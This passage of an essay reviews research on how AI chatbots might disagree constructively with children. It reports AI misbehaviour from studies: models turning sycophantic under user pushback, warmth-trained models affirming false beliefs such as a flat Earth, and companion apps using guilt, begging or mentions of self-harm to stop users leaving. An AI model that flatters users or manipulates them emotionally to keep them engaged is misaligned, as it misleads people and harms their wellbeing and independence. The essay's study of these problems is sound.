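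The study was small and measured memory and ownership. We can't tell from it whether friction made anyone reason better or whether a 13-year-old would tolerate it.

### Objecting to a claim, and admitting doubt

An AI can object to Maya's claim ("You don't know why Jess didn't invite you") or to Maya herself ("You're being childish"). Darnon and colleagues worded objections in two ways in an experiment, and their results suggest that people are more willing to doubt their own answer after the first kind. The evidence that people also learn more from it is weak, but it is enough to justify leaving out insults, because a developer loses very little by doing so.

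Vagueness is a bigger problem. If the AI qualifies its objection so heavily that Maya misses it, she may take the reply as approval, as people did with the neutral replies. The AI can be gentle with her and still point out the gap in her reasoning clearly.

An AI could also present its view as a second opinion that might be wrong. The adult in the Geneva village experiment admitted doubt whenever a child switched sides, so the children couldn't finish the task by deferring to the adult. Admitting doubt could also make a child feel less incompetent, which could make the child less likely to comply superficially.

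This suits Maya's case because the AI doesn't know what Jess was thinking. But if a boy believes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, an AI that claimed to be unsure would mislead him, and he might keep the wrong answer. In Tudge's balance-beam study, children often gave up better reasoning for worse when nobody told them which was right.

The AI should therefore express as much doubt as the question warrants. It also shouldn't give wrong answers on purpose to get a child thinking. Some of the Geneva children improved after arguing with an adult who did this, but the evidence for lasting gains was clearer when the adult was right. We can only guess how children respond when a chatbot admits it might be wrong.

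A third possibility is to look for an answer that fits both views. Research on peers gives this some support, since children seemed to gain more when researchers told them to reach agreement. Maya could be right that it was unkind to leave her out and wrong that Jess dislikes her. An AI could say so without asking her to give up her whole view.

When the boy says 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, there is no sensible compromise for the AI to offer, but it could explain that 35 is bigger than 4 and that this probably misled him. It is unclear whether having to reach agreement helps a child who is talking to a chatbot, since the child can close it.

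### Two agents that disagree

A developer could also have two AI agents disagree in front of the child, as the cartoon students do in Lehman and Graesser's tutoring program, although that experiment's results were too uncertain to prove much.

In *DocuTeam*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on event planning. Twenty people improved partly written plans while several AI agents discussed the draft. The DocuTeam agents started discussions themselves, attached them to particular parts of the document, and challenged each other and the user. In the comparison system, users had to start and steer the agents' discussions from a side panel.

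Two experienced event planners rated the plans without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the DocuTeam plans higher for novelty (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.68), relevance (3.30 compared with 2.78) and specificity (3.25 compared with 2.28), but not reliably higher for workability. The participants were no more confident in those plans or satisfied with them. Some felt less certain because the agents had contradicted their ideas or given them more to think about.

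This suggests that challenge can improve people's work without making them feel better about it, which is a problem for developers who judge a design by users' ratings. But both systems had several agents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from disagreement. It may have come from agents commenting on the right paragraph at the right time.

One agent could speak up for Maya and another for Jess, but Maya might easily listen to the first and ignore the second. The first agent would also have to take her side whatever she had done, so it would be sycophantic even with the second agent there. Two agents seem better suited to questions with evidence on both sides, such as whether a school should ban phones, where a child doesn't already favour one side.

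### A deliberately adversarial AI

Han and Martelaro (2026) report the most direct trial of a combative AI in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students, with an average age of 25, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes to their city. Each student made a first draft and then spent about 15 minutes in one of three conditions.

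One group reviewed their own work without help. A second group followed written steps for thinking about who might object to the design and why. A third group worked with an AI agent that followed much the same steps but made the objections itself. The agent raised four objections, each from the point of view of someone the website would affect. The students labelled each one as useful or not, and could mark parts of the design as closed to criticism. The agent then raised four more. Professional designers had told the researchers that this sort of conflict needs to be forceful, so the researchers gave the agent an adversarial tone.

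All three groups then revised their designs. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Reviewed own work | Followed written steps | Faced the adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| How far students reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| How far the activity changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

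Students whose ideas the AI challenged edited more ideas, reconsidered more and reported a bigger change in their thinking than students who reviewed their own work. These differences were large and statistically reliable. In one case, the AI objected that residents might feel ignored if the website automatically merged their reports with other people's. The student changed the design so the website would add each resident's name to the existing report.

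The AI's advantage over the written steps is much less clear. The two groups reconsidered their designs equally, and the small difference in edits could easily be due to chance. Han and Martelaro write that students who faced the AI generated and discarded more ideas than those who followed the steps. But the difference in new ideas wasn't statistically reliable, and one group discarded four ideas while the other discarded three.

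Much of the benefit may therefore have come from considering other people's objections, which a sheet of paper could prompt. But three of the 15 students who used the written steps neither added nor revised anything. One said it would take a day or two to work out what the tensions were. The AI's concrete objections may have been easier to act on.

The researchers counted changes and asked students for their opinions, but they didn't have independent judges rate the designs. More editing is a good sign only if the edits improved the designs.

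The result also seems to conflict with the French wording experiment, in which harsh messages made students less willing to doubt their own answers. Several differences could explain this. The harsh French messages questioned the reader's competence, while the AI attacked the design on behalf of residents and city staff. The French students thought they were dealing with a fellow student, whereas the design students knew that an AI had written the objections. One of them "skipped the aggressive tone" and concentrated on the information. The design students had studied design for about four years on average, so they were probably used to criticism of their work. They also had some control over what the AI criticised next.

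The tone may also have done harm that the trial couldn't detect, because every student who faced the AI got the same adversarial style and there was no polite version for comparison. Students rated the experience as fairly enjoyable on average, but one said the agent had criticised "every aspect I think of" and made the earlier design seem worthless.

The trial is therefore evidence that a harsh tone doesn't always stop adults from revising their work. It gives developers no reason to prefer a harsh tone, especially with a 13-year-old who is talking about her friend rather than a website.

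### Objecting by default, caving in and holding out

A child learns very little from an objection that comes no matter what the child says. Some developers might try to fix flattery by making an AI object to whatever the user says, but its objections would then be similarly uninformative.

Suppose half of Maya's plans are bad. If an AI objects to 80% of her bad plans and 20% of her good ones, its objections are quite informative, because a plan it objects to has an 80% chance of being bad. If it objects to all of her plans, the chance is still 50%, as it was before she asked. An AI that approves of every plan is just as useless as a judge, although one that always objects might happen to mention a good argument.

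Experiments with people also count against automatic objection. Children in the Geneva study gained nothing from an opponent whose village had no pattern. An AI that objected by default would also argue with children who were right, and some of them would believe the AI.

Opposition might be more useful as an exercise with a clear purpose. Han and Martelaro describe an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could, under the right conditions, improve the decisions of groups predicting risks. A debating club could reasonably ask an AI to attack its case the night before a competition, because the members would have chosen the opposition and would know what to expect.

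An AI can also fail by caving in. In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back, which suggests that the risk is real. If Maya types "NO, she's HORRIBLE" and the AI suddenly agrees, she learns that insisting works, much as a child can learn this from coercive conflict.

The AI needs to distinguish pressure from reasons, which isn't always easy. "She's horrible" might be only anger, or it might be Maya's first attempt to describe months of unkindness. Asking what Jess has done would be better than agreeing or repeating the objection.

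An AI that stops arguing only when Maya agrees makes the opposite mistake. It would reward her for saying she agrees, which she could do without changing her mind. Similarly, one participant in the friction study got past the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters.

The AI would do better to state its doubt, respond to any new reasons Maya gives, and then leave the decision to her, because it is her friendship. But if a plan could put a child in danger, an AI should be more persistent and direct the child to an adult.

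Nobody knows how many objections in one conversation are too many for a child. The design students got eight in about 15 minutes, and only about half of the labels they gave those objections were "useful". A child who has just been left out probably needs one or two, so the AI should choose the ones that matter most.

### Can an AI be warm and still disagree?

Research on how often adolescents disagree suggests that conflict does more good, or at least less harm, in supportive relationships. Perhaps an AI should therefore be warm, so that children can take its objections well.

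*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* shows a problem with this. The researchers had a model rewrite ChatGPT's replies in real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts, then trained five models on the result. They compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

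On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm it. The gap in errors rose to 11.9 points when the user's message mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

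Ordinary side effects of training don't seem to be the cause, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when the researchers trained them on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The tested models are now old, and commercial developers may use better training methods. The main tests used factual questions, although the researchers found early signs that warm models also approve too readily when giving personal advice.

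These findings may not conflict, because they concern different kinds of warmth. In the research on adolescents, a supportive relationship means that two people have treated each other well over time, whereas in the experiments on models, warmth is a style of writing. If a loyal friend of three years tells a teenager that she is being unfair, she will probably forgive it. A chatbot doesn't earn the same trust by starting a message with "I'm so sorry".

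An AI should aim to be kind about a child's feelings without letting those feelings affect its judgement of the facts. Removing all kindness wouldn't be a good answer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected people about equally in a warm style and a machine-like one, so a cold AI that flatters is no safer than a warm one.

The researchers suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly and honestly, such as skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would work. Developers can at least check for the problem by giving a model Maya's message with and without a line about crying all evening and seeing whether its opinion of her plan changes. Her tears are a reason to word the reply more gently, but they don't make it more likely that Jess meant to hurt her.

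### What people choose, and who should decide

Even a well-designed AI that disagrees can't help people who won't talk to it. In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 American adults briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then asked the participants which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to.

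Most participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. The study's test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. The result didn't depend on the topic or on which chatbot they tried first.

People who preferred the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. So people weren't necessarily misled about the quality of the advice, and many just wanted something else from the conversation, as Maya might.

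However, 45% preferred one of the other two. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so an AI that challenged people had little time to show it could also be persuaded. We also don't know what 13-year-olds would choose.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update gave more weight to users' feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, and that the few users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI's own rules already discouraged sycophancy at the time, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules. A developer's rule against flattery is therefore weak evidence that its model doesn't flatter.

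One response is to let users choose how much disagreement they get. Several participants in the friction study wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and helping directly. Lee and colleagues also argue that people should be able to adjust how strongly agents challenge them. But Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles would solve the problem, because most people in their study chose flattery.

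The opposite response is to let the developer decide, which can be criticized as paternalistic. A company that overrides what people ask for assumes it knows better, and it plainly doesn't know better about Maya's friendship. Teenagers also have good reason to resent a lecture they didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an aim of benefiting users without imposing the company's own idea of what is good for society, and those two goals can conflict.

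The objection is weaker for children than for adults, since adults routinely limit children's choices for their benefit. It is also weaker when a company removes flattery from a model than when it adds opposition. A company that trains a model not to praise Maya's plan without grounds leaves her free to carry it out, but it takes a side if it has the model argue her out of the plan.

A reasonable compromise would let children control how and when the AI disagrees, but not whether it is honest. Maya could say she only wants to talk tonight, and the AI could leave its doubts for later, but she couldn't set it to tell her she is always right. Parents might have some say too, although if a child could see that a parent had set the AI to argue, its disagreement would seem insincere, like a devil's advocate's.

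OpenAI's published rules are roughly in line with this. In an early 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to be a firm sounding board instead of a source of constant praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. In the October 2025 version, it forbids relationships with users that undermine their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It also wants models to help people handle the wider world themselves rather than make decisions for them.

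That version includes an example of how to doubt a claim gently. A user who shows no distress says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The recommended reply mentions coincidence and asks about times when what the newscasters said didn't match the user's thoughts. This is a good question, because the answer could count against the belief. But the reply begins by telling the user they seem to have noticed "a strong link", which some people would hear as agreement.

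OpenAI has separate rules for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits to encouraging offline relationships and to treating teenagers without condescension but not as adults. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17. If a teenager asks for a quick answer to homework, it can respond with questions and steps instead, and teenagers or their parents can set hours when this is the default. ChatGPT for Teens should also not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

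Anthropic is trying to make its model both warm and honest, a combination that the study of warm models found difficult. In 2024 it described wanting the model to have a "warm relationship" with users, as the study notes. More recently it has treated flattery in relationship advice as a fault to correct through training.

The guiding questions in ChatGPT for Teens are mainly for schoolwork, where there is usually a right answer and a teacher who will eventually mark the work. Maya's question is harder because the AI has only her account, nobody will mark the answer, and she may act on it before school on Monday.

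## Should an AI stage quarrels or help with real ones?

A good reply might change what Maya thinks about Jess, but Maya still has to face her on Monday. Developers could try to help with that in four ways. They could build a companion that behaves like a friend with needs of its own, so that Maya gets used to dealing with a friend's needs. They could let her rehearse the conversation with Jess, or have the AI coach her to find out Jess's side. Or they could bring both girls into one chat and have the AI mediate.

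The case for helping with real quarrels is stronger than the case for staging new ones. Adults who practise with an AI handle simulated conflicts better afterwards, but researchers have rarely checked whether their own relationships improve. The studies with children are very small. The case for a companion that acts hurt is the weakest, because some companion apps already use displays of hurt to keep people from leaving.

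### A companion that can refuse or be hurt

An AI companion could be designed to act bored with a game, refuse a third turn in goal, and act hurt when a child tells its secret. The child would have to bargain with it and sometimes apologise. The companion would have nothing at stake, but the child might still get some practice, as children may from pretend play.

The best argument for this design comes from imaginary friends. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor and her colleagues have interviewed hundreds of children and adults about them. *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) reports that about 65% of children have one by the age of seven, or 37% if toys are excluded and only invisible friends count. Many are loving and obedient, as adults tend to expect, but others are bossy and argumentative, won't share, and refuse to play what the child wants. One child complained, "She hits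 me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair."

Some children invent imaginary companions who are difficult. They could have invented anybody, so they presumably get something out of the difficulty. Children with imaginary companions also tend to have more advanced social understanding and to be less shy, although sociable children may be more likely to invent friends in the first place. Of 86 children with invisible friends, 83 showed no sign of thinking that the friend was real. Perhaps children could also enjoy a quarrel with a chatbot, knowing that it was pretend.

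A child makes up both sides of a quarrel with an imaginary friend. To have the friend refuse to share, she may have to think of a reason why someone would refuse, and any practice she gets at handling conflict could come from doing that. A chatbot would come up with the reason for her. She can also forget an imaginary friend whenever she likes, while a company may lose money if she stops using its chatbot.

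Young people are also less clear that a chatbot is pretending. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 who used AI companions, most of whom used ChatGPT. They were much older than most children with invisible friends. While 77% knew that AI can't feel, nearly a quarter believed that it could. A girl who believes AI can feel will think she has harmed someone if a companion tells her she has hurt it.

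*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, reports that users sometimes felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence or by an offline relationship, even though they knew the companion was artificial.

### How companion apps hold on to people

Some apps already take advantage of users' manners and feelings when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

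On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so companions don't have to behave this way.

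De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average number of messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begged them not to leave, because Jessie needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
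| Protested that they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complained about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretended to grab them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the plain goodbye did, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the reasons were curiosity and anger rather than guilt. Begging was one of the least effective tactics, and some people mocked it. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

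These people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, though, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. Even so, about half of those who replied to the begging were polite. A child who has confided in a companion for a year could find it much harder to leave.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a woman had a romantic relationship with an AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It told her not to wear a dress to a party because people would look at her. When she wanted to break up, it begged her not to leave and mentioned self-harm and suicide.

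A well-meaning developer could object that these companions display the wrong needs, and that acting hurt when a child breaks a promise is different from acting hurt when she goes to bed. The distinction is fair, but a company that earns more when children stay online longer has a reason to blur it. A child also can't easily tell whether a display of hurt is meant to teach her something or to keep her online.

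*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions avoid showing vulnerability, fear or suffering unless this serves a clear purpose that outweighs the harm. By that standard, a character that refuses a request is easier to defend than one that acts hurt. In a football game, the character could refuse to go in goal again because it is the child's turn, without claiming to suffer. It should have no needs concerning how long she plays or whom else she sees, and it should let her leave without protest. Researchers would still have to show that children treat their friends better after playing with such a character.

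### Rehearsing a hard conversation

In a rehearsal, the AI also plays someone who objects or gets upset, but the child knows that it is an exercise and that it will end. The rehearsal is meant to prepare her for a conversation with a person.

In *Rehearsal* (2023), Shaikh and colleagues built one of the first such systems with a modern language model. The user picks a conflict, such as an argument with a boss about a promotion, and the simulated person starts by complaining. The system names the tactic behind each message the user writes, suggests alternatives, and can show how the simulated person might react to each.

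An ordinary language model was a poor opponent. It conceded within a few messages and proposed solutions even when the user had offered none. When Shaikh and colleagues had the model track how close the dispute was to being settled, it conceded too little, whatever the user said. It conceded at roughly the right time only when it also had to identify each tactic. A model that concedes too easily can spoil a rehearsal too, because a child who practises with it could conclude that any apology will do.

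The researchers tested the system on 40 American adults. Everyone saw a four-minute training video and a list of tactics, and half also practised with the AI. Each person then argued by chat with a researcher who was playing a part and didn't know who had practised. The table shows how often, on average, people used each tactic.

| Tactic in the final argument | Practised with the AI | Video and list only |
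|---|---|---|
| Discussing what each side needs | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposing a solution | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Using threats or pressure | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appealing to rules or rights | About 0 | 0.5 |

People who had practised did no better on a quiz about the tactics, so practice seems to have changed what they did more than what they knew. But the researcher followed a rule, retaliating against pressure and softening after repeated cooperation, whereas a friend may stay angry however well someone argues.

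*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on a related skill. In the trial, 968 American adults comforted an AI character who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Each person did this three times, and some got personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations.

Of the people with an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of people who watched two short training videos and 2.9% of people who got no feedback. The last group had just as many practice conversations, so practice without feedback seems to achieve little. People with a coach asked more questions that encouraged the character to talk and gave less unsolicited advice.

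An AI scored these conversations, although human judges also tended to find the higher-scoring ones more empathic. The main limitation is that Kumar and colleagues used chats with an AI to measure the improvement, so it may not carry over to a conversation with an upset friend.

Some evidence suggests that practice with an AI can carry over to conversations with people. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (2025), researchers randomly assigned health professionals to practise with an AI patient or to study written material on the same subject. Before and afterwards, both groups talked to people trained to play patients, and the AI practice improved these conversations. But the professionals were learning a skill they needed at work, and the patients weren't their friends.

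The closest trial with children is reported in *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026). In it, 28 children aged 9 to 11 joined a group chat in which two AI characters were already arguing. An AI mentor used a traffic light to get them to stop, think and then act. Afterwards, the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages, and they felt safe trying things out because nobody would hold their words against them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the children actually cope better, and they may feel more confident after any friendly session with a new technology.

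None of these trials measured what happened in anyone's own friendships. Rehearsal could also backfire if Maya treats it as a prediction of how Jess will react. An AI can build its version of Jess only from what Maya tells it, so if Maya describes Jess as cruel, the simulated Jess will probably be cruel too. Maya would do better to practise her own part, such as how to raise the subject without accusing Jess.

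### Coaching a child to ask the other person

A coach would try to get Maya to consider what Jess thinks. Asking her to imagine it is not very reliable. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone more accurately after asking for that person's view, but not after trying to imagine it. Imagining can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. If Maya is angry, she may attribute bad reasons to Jess and become surer of them.

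An AI that guesses for her has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues surveyed young adults in relationships and found that over half of those who turned to AI after a quarrel used it to work out what their partner was thinking or doing. One woman said her partner's AI, which had only his side of the story, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She worried about ending up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other".

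A coach should therefore help Maya find out why Jess didn't invite her. It could point out that Jess may have a reason Maya hasn't heard, and suggest asking, "I saw you had people round on Saturday. Was there a reason you didn't invite me?" It wouldn't need to guess the answer or tell Maya to forgive Jess. Maya will learn something useful even if Jess answers unkindly.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, tested an AI counsellor on real relationships. They recruited 258 adults, mostly British, who had a specific problem with their partner. About half discussed it with Amanda for 20 to 30 minutes. The others spent a similar time on a writing task, describing a recent disagreement and then considering how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it.

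Two weeks later, both groups were less distressed about the problem, communicated better about it and were slightly more satisfied with their relationships. On nearly all of the 14 measures, the chatbot did no better than the writing task. Every participant got one or the other, so we can't tell how much would have improved anyway. Some improvement might be expected without any help, because people who sign up about a problem may do so when it is at its worst.

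Amanda's instructions might explain why it had no advantage. Vowels and colleagues told it to validate people's feelings, stay close to what they said, and save its suggestions for the end. They didn't tell it to have people look at the problem as a neutral outsider would, which was the main purpose of the writing task. A coach that did both might do better, but a good set of written questions would be hard to outperform.

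In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the people who used AI to help them communicate saw little or no longer-term effect on their relationships. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. Developers could treat this decline as a sign that a coach is working, although companies that sell subscriptions may not want use to fall.

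People's own reports are also hard to interpret. A participant in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) said AI had helped them get along with others and "not cause conflict". That could mean they now handle disagreements well, or that they keep quiet when they should object.

### Mediating between two children

A mediator avoids the main weakness of a coach because it hears both sides. It also helps with a quarrel that matters to both children, who will have to live with the result.

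The closest precedent in child development is mediation training for parents, who learn to guide their children's quarrels without ruling on them. Suppose a brother and sister both want the games console. A parent who mediates hears both sides and lets the children work out a deal. Like an AI, the parent knows more than the children and could easily settle the matter, but the training teaches the parent not to, so the children do the reasoning. Pupils who mediate at school work the same way, but they are a looser precedent because they have roughly the same standing as the children they help.

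An AI helping with a quarrel would lack some advantages that a parent has. A parent knows that the sister always gives in when she is tired, can take the controller away if somebody throws it, and will be there tomorrow when the deal fails.

Research on machine mediators for children has barely started. In 2018, Shen, Slovak and Jung tried a small robot with preschool children as they played together. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), the robot alerted the children when a quarrel began, then took them through the steps of a school mediation programme. One prompt began, "Telling each other what you want/how you feel can help." But a person was secretly operating the robot, so the study shows more about whether children respond to such prompts than about whether a machine can tell a quarrel from a noisy game.

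Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, reversed the roles and had 12 children aged 9 to 11 mediate between two invented pupils, Nova and Dali. Half the children talked to a pair of crocheted robots, and the other half used only a tablet. Most enjoyed the activity, and many said it made them feel better about themselves. But their scores on a quiz about mediation showed no learning, and the robots did no better than the tablet. The children had to read their lines from a script, which some found difficult, so a simpler version might have taught them more.

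*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports the best recent trial with adults. In it, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a customer who said he had received the wrong basketball jersey. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator intervened, but didn't reliably change after the human mediator did. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. However, talks still broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

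The trial was also easier than real mediation in two ways. An AI always played the customer, so the mediator had only one person's feelings to manage. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology. Two children who have fallen out may not know what they want most, and may not tell a chatbot if they do.

Zhang and colleagues' ASIDE system involves two real people and gives the AI a smaller role. It turns a couple's past text-message argument into a cartoon scene, with thought bubbles showing the AI's guesses about what each person was thinking. Each partner corrects the guesses alone, then they watch the scene together and see where one has misread the other. The guesses don't have to be right, because a wrong one gives the partners something to correct.

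Ten couples tried it and said they could observe their argument from the outside. But people who volunteer to revisit a quarrel together are already willing to talk, and two 13-year-olds in the middle of one may not be. One interviewee expected an AI that intervened during a quarrel to backfire.

A school could also use AI before a human mediator gets involved. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) proposes that an AI help people prepare for mediation and that a person run the joint meeting. In a school with pupil mediators, an AI might help each child work out what to say, and the mediator would still see both children's faces when they met.

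### When pushback should wait

Coaching and mediation assume that a child has fallen out with a rough equal and that both children might want to make up. Those assumptions don't hold for bullying. A boy whose classmates take his lunch every day doesn't need to consider their point of view or practise a better apology. If an AI encourages him to repair the relationship, it may send him back to the people who are hurting him and suggest that he is partly to blame. Mediation could be worse, because he might agree to anything in front of them.

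Children who are being bullied may not call it bullying, so the AI should ask whether this has happened before, whether the child is afraid, and what happens if they say no. It will sometimes mistake a quarrel for bullying, which may lead a teacher to have an unnecessary conversation, or miss real bullying, which may leave the child to go on suffering. When the AI can't tell which it is, it should help the child talk to an adult and leave any advice about making up until later.

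The same applies to abuse, which is harder to handle because the adult at home may be the abuser. The AI should help the child reach a safe adult, who may not be a parent, and shouldn't ask the child to see the abuser's side.

The trial of Amanda provides no evidence about such cases, because Vowels and colleagues excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts, violence or frequent emotional abuse. They still later found three conversations with a possible safety concern, and Amanda explored the concern in only one. It didn't check on the safety of someone who said they "feel like just giving up". A chatbot that handles ordinary quarrels well may therefore miss the ones it should refer to someone else.

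If a child is very upset but in no danger, the AI can delay its pushback. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted an AI to acknowledge their feelings first and raise the other person's view once they had calmed down. If Maya is crying at midnight, the AI can wait until morning to ask what Jess meant, but it still shouldn't agree that Jess hates her.

### What the law covers

American laws on chatbots deal mainly with suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pass for human. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August survey by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts around 100 state bills on chatbots that year. Sixteen had become law, and ten of those had specific provisions for minors.

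California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was the model for many of them. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and bans sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. For minors, it also requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a reminder to take a break every three hours. As JCOTS describes it, the law has no rule against flattering a child or making her feel guilty about leaving.

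New York's law on AI companions is more relevant to the problem of simulated needs. According to McStay, it requires recurring reminders that the program can't feel human emotion. A companion that told a child she had hurt its feelings would have to keep contradicting itself.

Most of the later state proposals include limits on manipulative design for minors, which could cover making a child feel guilty for saying goodbye. But they also tend to exempt video game characters, so a football character with simulated needs might not be covered at all. JCOTS recommended that Virginia go further by requiring chatbots to limit sycophancy by default and banning manipulative features that make it harder to leave a chat, but these recommendations were not law.

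By August, the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would require chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, but Congress had passed no law on chatbots. Another proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions, including any that might teach them to handle a quarrel.

In June, the British government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, along with limits on "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. It had not defined that phrase when McStay wrote about it in July. In the British survey, only about 5% of teenage users gave romance or sex as a reason for using AI companions, and the most common reason was advice. A rule about romance would therefore not cover a chatbot that tells a boy he was right to drop his best friend.

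Some voluntary rules are more specific. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers should not imply that it has feelings, which would rule out a companion that acts hurt. In June, the engineering body IEEE published a technical standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, with recommendations on sycophancy, manipulation, emotional entanglement and child protection. McStay, who chaired the group that wrote it, acknowledges that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in their rules.
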